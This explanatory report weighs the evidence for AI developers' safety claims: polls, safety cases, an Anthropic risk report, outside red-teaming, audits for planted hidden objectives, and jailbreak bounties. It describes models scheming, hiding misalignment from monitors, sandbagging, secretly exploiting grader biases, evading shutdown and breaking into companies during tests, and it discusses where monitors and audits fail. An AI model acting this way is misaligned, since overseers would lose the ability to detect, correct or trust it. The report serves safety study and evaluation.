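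Trust in government also depends on who is governing. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%, after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. A government's endorsement of a model could therefore lose credibility with many people after the next election. Endorsements by national governments may also persuade more people in other countries than in the United States, where only 31% of people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore (Stanford HAI, 2026).

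Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 US adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The survey was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. University researchers and international bodies were trusted most, but one in five people chose no one. That share was 35% among people who had never used AI, 30% among those very concerned about its long-term impact, and 26% among those who knew the most about what current systems can do. Better public understanding of AI may therefore not make developers' claims easier to believe.

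Support in these polls depends a good deal on wording. In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Support was 65% in AIPI's poll, which asked about a formal government review, gave an argument on each side and let people answer "not sure". The two proposals differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

A poll can show what an audience already thinks and which messengers it might listen to, but not whether anyone would change their mind, because respondents see no evidence and answer only once. Verasight came closer to testing this with a small experiment on a bill that would transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Half the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the rest read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it, a difference that could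 be due to chance.

### How doctors read industry-funded research

Medicine offers better experiments, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products and doctors must decide whether to act on the results. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, approached 503 American internists with summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) reports that 269 took part. The researchers randomly made each trial's rigor high, medium or low by changing features such as blinding, sample size, dropout rates and length of follow-up. They also varied the funding statement at random, so a difference in how doctors rated otherwise identical trials had to come from that statement.

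BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reported that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, even when the methods were the same. They did prefer drugs from more rigorous trials, but Kesselheim said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2012) that they had downgraded industry-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies".

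The researchers thought this was a mistake. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigor, rather than its funding, should be a primary determinant of its credibility. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, agreed. But the doctors had reason to be skeptical. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* notes that industry-funded trials report positive conclusions more often than others, and that companies' internal documents have revealed selective reporting. Readers can't learn from a summary of a well-blinded trial about other trials that the company left unpublished. A field experiment on auditors' pay also suggests that who pays a checker can affect what the checker reports.

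If anything, the 1/d limit implies that readers who suspect a source should discount its best studies most, since those have the most evidential value to lose. But rigorous methods may leave a sponsor less room to cheat, which would justify a smaller discount. The doctors discounted studies by a similar amount at every level of rigor, which could mean that the two effects canceled out or that the doctors were simply wary of industry.

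The participants knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding disclosure, which may have led them to pay more attention to the funder than they would at work. Later experiments found less of an effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized trial among Dutch psychiatrists, summaries that disclosed industry funding scored 4.64 for credibility and those that didn't scored 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

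The Dutch psychiatrists responded to the conclusion instead. They rated the credibility of trials with negative results at 5.10 on average and trials with positive results at 4.29. This gap was no larger when the summary disclosed industry funding, so the extra weight that bad news from an interested party deserves can't fully explain it. The psychiatrists seem to have been suspicious of good news in general. If regulators read safety reports the same way, a developer would gain little by publishing only passing results.

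### Certification labels

A certificate, unlike a funding disclosure, is meant to give the reader a reason to believe. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification because careful and careless companies look alike in the market. They argue that more disclosure by companies would not be enough, because a company that documents its system's flaws reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids that risk. Even professional investors struggle to judge companies. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

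The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which promotes certification. Its argument is about how markets work and doesn't show whether a label would raise a particular skeptic's trust. Only an experiment with real labels and real skeptics could show that. The medical studies give reason for caution, because a line of text about the funder had a large effect in one of them and little or none in the other two. The polls suggest that much would depend on who issued the certificate.

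### Eight weeks of argument about AI catastrophe

The doctors read short summaries, but the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagreed about AI far more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project, which ran in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a 2025 journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subject was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

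Eleven participants were worried about this. They were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The other eleven, who were largely unworried, were nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and two subject experts. Over the eight weeks, the median unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which they tried to summarize each other's views.

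Hardly anyone changed their forecast much. The unworried group's median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, rather than anything the other side had said. The median unworried participant would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12% to the worried group's 20%.

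Participants also estimated how their forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. The table gives each group's median forecast of catastrophe if each event happens and if it does not. The researchers calculated the "if not" figures from the participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Unworried: if it happens / if not | Worried: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
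| Superforecasters as a group change their minds about AI risk | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Progress toward technologies that could cause extinction | 0.75% / 0.19% | 25% / 25% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| Government requires tests before release | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |

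The outside test was among the best questions for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would shrink the gap of 22.7 percentage points between them by only about 1.2. If testing found dangerous abilities, the unworried group's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. A developer hoping to reassure the worried group would want years of outside testing to find no such abilities, but even then that group's median forecast would be almost 23%.

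Each group would change its views a lot if experts it already respected changed their minds, and more than it would in response to tests. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely be treating the experts' change of mind as a sign of important new information than conforming.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate. The unworried group expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. The two groups' forecasts of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%. Some unworried participants regarded a 1% risk as high, and one thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.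 This suggests that two sides can agree on precautions even when their forecasts differ widely.

These forecasts date from just after the release of GPT-4, and AI has since advanced faster than many people expected. In the institute's earlier tournament in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. This may not have changed their views on the risk of catastrophe. AI has also since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which should barely affect either group's forecast, according to the participants' own estimates in 2023.

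### Unfamiliarity or different worldviews

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) proposes that some experts doubt AI's existential risk because they don't know the research on it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Participants formed two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of those who knew little about methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the methods well.

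These correlations don't show that ignorance causes the doubt, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship program that funded the study. Field tried to test the effect of arguments directly by randomly assigning each participant one of four readings, three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None had a statistically significant effect on beliefs, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 per reading, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. Still, the unworried forecasters had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and changed their beliefs no more than Field's readers did, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

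*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the disagreements by whether they concern definitions, facts, causes or morals. A safety test bears most directly on disagreements about facts. It helps less when the two sides disagree about what would cause a disaster, because they will interpret the same result differently. For the worried forecasters, a clean test result did not rule out a dangerous future system, so more clean results would do little to reduce the disagreement.

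A developer might therefore do better to let skeptics choose the tester and agree in advance on what each result would mean. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study similarly picked their own questions, although most of those questions had little power to change minds.

No published experiment appears to have tested what evidence about an AI developer would convince a hostile government or a rival laboratory. The forecasters were volunteers chosen partly for their willingness to collaborate, and the doctors gained nothing by pretending to doubt a trial. A government or rival may publicly deny evidence it privately believes, because admitting that a developer is safe could weaken its case for restrictions or its bargaining position. A study of such skeptics would have to look at what they do after seeing the evidence, since the trust they report could be part of the negotiation.

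## Developers' own reports and safety cases

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from documents its developer wrote. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, safeguards and test results. A safety framework states in advance which abilities the company would consider dangerous and what precautions it would then take. A risk report assesses the danger from the company's main models together, including any it uses only in-house. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card with every release and a risk report every three to six months, and is adding separate reports on misbehavior in between.

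Risk reports are a recent invention. Anthropic wrote its first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models acting on their own would contribute to a catastrophe. In April 2026 Anthropic still rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models, and in August it raised its rating to "low".

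### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It explains why evidence such as test scores should reassure anyone, which the scores alone do not. Companies in six British industries write safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early account of what a safety case for advanced AI might contain. The developer argues that the chance of a particular system causing a catastrophe, in a particular setting and over a limited time, is below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1%. A regulator or another evaluator then judges the argument.

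Their method has six steps, which the behavior claim can illustrate:

1. Define the whole system and the decision. For a public chatbot, this means the model, the filters that block dangerous answers and the staff who review suspicious accounts.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as "a user gets serious help with a biological weapon".
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the weights and that every request passes through the filters.
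4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyze, such as one copy of the model and the filter that checks its answers.
5. Show that no part is likely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The result is a tree with the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Evaluators can attach a probability to each sub-claim. If the main claim needs five independent sub-claims, each 95% likely, it is only 77% likely. For the main claim to have just a 0.1% chance of being false, each of the five could have only about a 0.02% chance. Backup defenses reduce the risk. If two defenses each fail once in 100 attacks and their failures are independent, both will fail only once in 10,000.

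A case can fail at step 3 even when the tests at step 5 are excellent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not cover those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. For those eleven months, any argument that assumed the filters covered all use had a false premise, though this doesn't show that any contractor got help with a weapon. Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in the August risk report.

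Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments available at step 5 into four kinds:

- *Inability:* the system could not cause the outcome even without restrictions. Testers list ways to cause it, design tasks that stand in for the hard parts, train the model on those tasks and show that it still fails. They also have to show that they are about as inventive as real attackers.
- *Control:* the system might cause the outcome if it were unrestricted, but the restrictions prevent it. Testers assume that the model or its users will try their best and show that the attempts fail.
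- *Trustworthiness:* the system could cause the outcome but reliably won't. A rare input that no tester tried can defeat this argument, and so can a model that behaves well only until it gets a good opportunity.
- *Deference:* AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved, and on biology Anthropic has begun to. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons and thinks that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic therefore has to rely on control rather than inability for that part of its safety case. On automating AI research, the company still relied on inability in June 2026, since the model remained well below its engineers. That argument is becoming harder to make. The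 blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of standing in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Safety cases also have a known weakness because the people who write them want to conclude that the system is safe. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed, the official who investigated proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would focus on how the system might fail. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping both. A competent outside team would write the risk case, and the evaluator would decide after hearing both sides argue, as in a court.

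### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's report covers three dangers: misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument is the most formal and comes close to being a safety case. It deals mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, and covers eight ways they might do lasting damage, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or copying themselves outside the company.

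Anthropic divides the misalignment that could arise naturally into three kinds. Some is already known. Some could be unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would appear across many situations. The rest could be unknown and appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic puts no numbers into this formula but argues qualitatively that at least one factor is low enough for each kind. For example, known misalignment certainly exists, so that argument depends on the other two factors. The eight numbered claims either assess the factors or defend the method.

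| Claim | Main evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | Some of it, on released models only |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehavior that the company has observed | Only the cases it found and published |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments in training models to misbehave, the training process, alignment tests | How earlier models behaved in public, but not how the company trained them |
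| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Similar evidence, plus the difficulty of carrying out such a plot | Very little |
| 5. Safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds in Claims 2 and 4 | Internal monitoring and restrictions | The description, but not the performance |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same defenses | The same |
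| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | The company's reasoning about the eight pathways | All of the reasoning |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of evading detection, and a lack of motive | Very little |

A determined skeptic would not accept Claim 1, which concerns "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to judge and restrain its models. Anthropic concedes in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Much of the later argument takes the form "we have not seen this, so it probably isn't there", which works only if Anthropic would notice a misaligned model. By the 1/d limit, clean results from a model that could hide its misalignment 90% of the time have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1. The tests behind Claim 1 have the same weakness, because a model that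 was good at hiding its misalignment could also hide that ability.

Thezvi, a friendlier reader, thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though not mainly because of the evidence Anthropic offers, and accepts Claim 3 for similar reasons. Thezvi disagrees outright with Claim 6. If misalignment were pervasive and still unknown, it would already have escaped the company's checks, so it is odd to expect those same checks to contain it.

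Claim 5 depends on the argument that a model trying to cause serious harm would need many attempts, that many of those would happen where monitors are watching, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. More attempts do make detection more likely if they are independent. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each of 20 independent attempts, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one. But if every attempt exploits the same blind spot, 20 attempts may be no easier to catch than one.

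The hacking incidents of 2026 show that serious misbehavior can go unnoticed in a company's own records for months when nobody has a reason to look for it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found a fourth break-in there in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering material for outside reviewers. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. All four break-ins happened in a partner's tests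 that were connected to the internet by mistake, so they don't directly measure the monitoring of internal work, which is the main subject of Claim 5.

Claim 7 is the easiest for outsiders to challenge because all of its reasoning is published. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work. Thezvi objects that much of the damage in OpenAI's incident was a side effect of what the models were trying to do, and that a company can't show it is ready for surprises by ruling out eight dangers it has already thought of. Claim 8 looks weakest to a foreign government. Anthropic argues that an actor would find it hard to corrupt a model secretly and would have little motive to try. A rival state may suspect that Anthropic itself, or the American government, could do it and would want to.

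Taken at face value, the claims would support the old rating of "very low", but moving to "low" was sensible because the argument depends on so many judgments. The report also includes a review by Claude, which objects, among other things, that the company may be indirectly training its models to do well on the alignment tests. A skeptic should give no weight to a model's approval of its own safety case, but its criticisms are still worth checking.

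Outsiders also have to take redacted text on trust. Anthropic redacted text from the April report that could help with misuse or was commercially sensitive, and showed the full version to an internal team set up to test such arguments. According to Anthropic, the trust that oversees the company gained the power in April to request outside review of risk reports, but thezvi observes that it did not use that power for the August report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it concluded that the February argument did not adequately support its conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the August text alone.

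### Whether a high-assurance case is possible

A high-assurance safety case is a thorough, auditable argument that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low, for instance 0.25% over a company's lifetime. Some safety researchers doubt that any frontier developer will produce one in time. One estimate puts the chance below 20% if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives within about four years.

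The developer would have to stop the most capable governments from stealing the weights, even if they made it a top priority, and hardly anyone expects an AI company to manage that so quickly. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its goals and waits for a chance to act on them. On this pessimistic view, all the evidence about a model's design and behavior is unlikely to look good, and even if it did, a well-informed expert might still see a 3% chance of scheming. Getting from 3% to 0.25% takes a further likelihood ratio of about 12. The developer might try to reach it by showing that its restrictions would contain a scheming model, but the same estimate gives a 40% chance that even a ratio of 10 is out of reach without unacceptable sacrifices. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research, but then somebody would have to show that those systems had not sabotaged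 it.

A specialist who spent months with a developer's models, data and staff might become personally convinced that a system was safe. Writing a complete argument that an auditor can check for gaps is much harder, because some of what convinced the specialist is experience and judgment that can't be documented. A developer could therefore know that its system is safe and still be unable to prove it to an outsider such as a foreign ministry.

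The best reply is to keep the method without the 0.25% figure. Even a safety case that supports only a 5% risk figure forces the developer to state its premises, so others can find the one that fails. Such a case can also change minds. Thezvi had been skeptical of risk reports in general but came to think that was a mistake, and would not have accepted Claim 5 without the evidence in this risk report. The four-year deadline isn't fixed, since governments could impose a delay on every developer at once.

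This is a good defense of writing safety cases, but it doesn't work for every audience. A 95% assurance would satisfy the company in the earlier example but not the foreign government. A weak case also does little good if nobody will stop the release when the case fails. The pessimists expect even the more responsible companies to release anyway and to justify it by saying that pausing alone would give less responsible companies the lead.

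### How published reports have held up

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined whether the results OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on dangerous abilities supported their conclusions, and found that the companies usually had not explained the connection. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and concluded that the model was close to the danger threshold but had not crossed it. Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human performance. Its hacking results were low enough to suggest safety, but it did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

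The analysis also found signs that companies were underestimating what their models can do. Testers have to make an effort to bring out a model's abilities, for instance by giving it suitable tools. If they don't, the model looks safer than it is.

| Developer | Low score | Higher score | Difference in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | Several attempts instead of one |
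| Anthropic, AI research tasks (Sonnet 3.6) | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the tasks |
| Meta, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers improved the setup |

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies disclose too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The examples show that the choice of method can change the same model's result from reassuring to alarming, but not how large the typical error is. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous after the correction, but the company's original reason for thinking so was wrong.

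Developers' reports have improved in some ways since 2025. On biology, developers have partly replaced the claim that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, which they had defended poorly, with claims about their safeguards. Anthropic now explains its reasoning at length in its risk reports, so critics can examine each claim. Disclosure across the industry is still poor, as the low scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest. But the index measures how much a company has published, and a company could score well with false figures.

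Whether a company has kept a commitment depends partly on how the company worded it. Anthropic's promise of a risk report every three to six months is easy to check, and the reports of February and August 2026 fit it. Anthropic also lists its voluntary commitments and the steps it has taken to meet them, but this list is less useful to a skeptic because the company chose the evidence and judged its own compliance. Companies can also change their commitments. Anthropic has issued eight versions of its safety framework since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. The May 26 version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. In June the company launched Mythos 5 and judged it to be below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The revision may well have been an improvement,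 but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. Thezvi now expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. This expectation credits companies with good judgment, but it also gives outsiders a reason not to treat the thresholds as binding.

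Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, make a more radical criticism. They argue that safety claims became acceptable because companies visibly managed risk, not because the tests themselves persuaded people. Companies ran tests, admitted that their methods had shortcomings and announced research programs to fix them. But the available tools, they argue, cannot deliver the guarantees that companies imply and regulators want. The usual training method teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, which improves the product but cannot remove every harmful ability. Testing cannot provide the missing guarantee either, because there are too many possible cases to check. For example, a program with 30 yes-or-no branches can run in about a billion ways.

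They are right that a company can have an impressive testing program and an unsafe model, so the program alone should reassure nobody. But evidence that falls well short of a guarantee can still change how likely it is that a model is safe, and almost every safety decision in medicine or aviation relies on such evidence. They also infer why people accepted the claims from what companies said and did, without measuring what audiences believed. The polls suggest the American public was never very persuaded.

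### The four sample claims

A developer can at least publish an exact definition of what it tested, including the version, the date and the safeguards that were switched on, though no document can show that customers are served the same model. Companies also correct their documents, for good reasons, so a reader who wants to hold a company to its word has to know which copy is in force. Anthropic's website has two copies of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In one, Anthropic says that its assessment of alignment risk remains "low", while the otherwise matching sentence in the other reads "very low".

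Published evidence is most useful for judging the behavior claim, and it mainly weakens that claim. Even a hostile reader can use Anthropic's reports that filters were off or that its models broke into real companies. Anthropic considers those break-ins more serious than the similar behavior in its earlier system cards, so someone who had read only the cards would have expected milder behavior. Good results are less convincing unless the developer describes the test fully enough for others to repeat it on the public model.

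Most of the evidence for a security claim has to stay private, so publishing the claim mainly makes it more precise. When a developer names the class of attacker it expects to stop, customers and courts can hold it to that claim if a thief from that class succeeds.

A risk report cannot settle whether a developer has carried out other large training runs, and it is already out of date when published. The August report covers events only up to July 15, a month before it came out, so it would not have to mention a training run that began on July 16. It would still be better than silence for a developer to publish a statement, signed by an executive, that it has carried out no other run above a given size. The statement would prove nothing when published, but it would give employees who knew otherwise a specific claim to contradict, and the developer would face more serious consequences for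 lying if one of them did.

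## Tests in which outsiders try to prove the claim false

Skeptics of a developer's report can try to break the system themselves. Security specialists call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real enemy does. If the skeptics fail, they have better evidence than a clean result from the developer's own tests, because they chose the methods, wanted to succeed and know how hard they tried. This makes it much less likely that the model was bound to pass.

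A failed attack is stronger evidence for a claim when the testers were more likely to find a real flaw. Since every attack fails if the claim is true, the likelihood ratio of a failure is 1 divided by the chance that the testers would miss a real flaw. If they would find one 80% of the time, the ratio is 5, which raises a skeptic's belief in the claim from 10% to 36%. The same skeptic's belief rises only to 11% if the testers would find a flaw 10% of the time, because the ratio is then 1.1.

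Developers control much of what determines whether outside testers will find a flaw. They decide which version the testers get, how long they have it, whether they can access the weights, and how much the developer pays for a successful attack. Skilled attackers won't spend a month pursuing a prize worth less than they usually earn in a week. Yet a developer can report that "outside experts found no serious flaw" whether those experts had two days of black-box queries or three months with the weights.

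A failed attempt to disprove a claim also persuades the skeptic who made it more than it persuades anyone else. A foreign ministry knows how hard its own people tried, but it has to trust that another tester made a serious effort. And a government that found a vulnerability might keep it secret and exploit it, so silence from the most capable attackers is very weak evidence that a system is secure.

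### The rule of three

Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the same small chance p of success. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So if all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

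After 3,000 failed attempts and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a million attempts across a popular service would produce about 1,000 successes. To bound the rate at 1 in a million, a developer would need three million failed attempts and no successes.

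The assumption that attempts are independent fails for real attackers. Many of them try the same well-known tricks, so 3,000 attempts may contain only 30 different ideas. The upper bound on the chance that a new idea works is then closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

Users of a public model also share what they learn. Suppose each of 1,000 attackers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a working method. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, the expected number of successes is one. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a method, and if the first to do so posts it online, all 1,000 can use it. Sharing therefore raises the expected number of successes to more than 600, although the model is the same. The 3/n bound describes attackers who, like the testers, work alone with the methods available at the time of the test, whereas users of a public model can share methods and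 use newer ones.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure how often testers would find a real flaw by planting one and asking others to look for it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to aim for high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even when its answers didn't suit the user. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of the graders, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases and conceal its objective. Four teams who knew none of this had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

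This fits the view that black-box access is too little, but one unsuccessful team is too few to tell how much of the difference came from access rather than skill or luck. The teams with the training data also had an advantage they might not have in practice, because the data contained documents describing the biases. A fault that arose by accident would probably come with no such description.

Human teams are scarce, so later work used AI agents as the investigators. Bricken and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, had an agent investigate the same model, and it identified the hidden objective in about 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. If the agent never raises a false alarm, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 from one run and about 1.7 from pooled runs. A skeptic who thought the developer's claim had a 10% chance of being true would raise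 that to 11% or 16%, respectively.

*AuditBench* (2026) widened the search to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models do not reveal these behaviors when asked directly. The automated investigators did best with black-box tools, which seems to contradict the experience of the four human teams. The likely explanation is that agents can use good tools badly, since some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agents that had them. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. It was easier to detect in models that learned it from written descriptions than in models that learned it from examples.

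Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which matters to regulators because it could make a dangerous model look weak. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested ten methods for detecting it in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which held back under certain conditions, and the other team could not reliably tell which ones they were. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The method is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for showing that it sandbagged.

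These experiments don't show how common hidden faults are in ordinary models, because the researchers planted the faults. The detection rates may not apply to ordinary models either. A planted fault is usually one distinct behavior, and the investigators know that one exists. A natural fault could be more diffuse, or it could be cruder and easier to spot, since nobody has trained the model to conceal it. A skilled saboteur could plant faults that are harder to find than these, and cryptographers have shown that some planted faults can be undetectable in principle. Detection rates also varied so much with the method of planting that no single figure should be applied to a commercial model.

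When testers look for planted faults, their failures predict how they will do on real models better than their successes do. If investigators miss a fault that their colleagues planted with an afternoon's training, nobody should rely on their clean report about an outside model. A skeptic could prepare several models, some with faults, and slip them in among those the developer's chosen testers examine. The skeptic could then use the testers' score to judge how far to trust their verdict on the real model.

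### Bounties and public challenges

A bounty pays outsiders who break a safeguard. In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of the filters that now protect its models against questions about weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless questions. Anthropic then built a more usable version and invited the public to attack it for a week in February 2025, with eight questions to get through.

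A separate competition the same year invited the public to make AI agents from many developers break their own rules (Zou et al., 2025).

| Challenge | Participants | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private bounty | 183 | about 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 339 | about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
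| Agent competition | nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | More than 60,000 successes, with failures by every agent |

The second result was the opposite of the first, but the two are consistent. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a discovery are compatible with a discovery rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. If the true rate was one per 3,700 hours, as in the public demonstration, the private bounty had a 44% chance of finding nothing. This comparison is only rough because the two systems differed. A thousand determined people working ten hours a week would put in 10,000 hours in one week, more than both groups combined.

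The agent competition also shows why attempts are not independent, since attacks that worked against one company's model often worked against others.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that testers of a later version of Anthropic's filters found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. With one success in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4.7/n, or 1 in 42,000 here. That is a large improvement if the testers resembled real attackers, but Anthropic recruited the testers.

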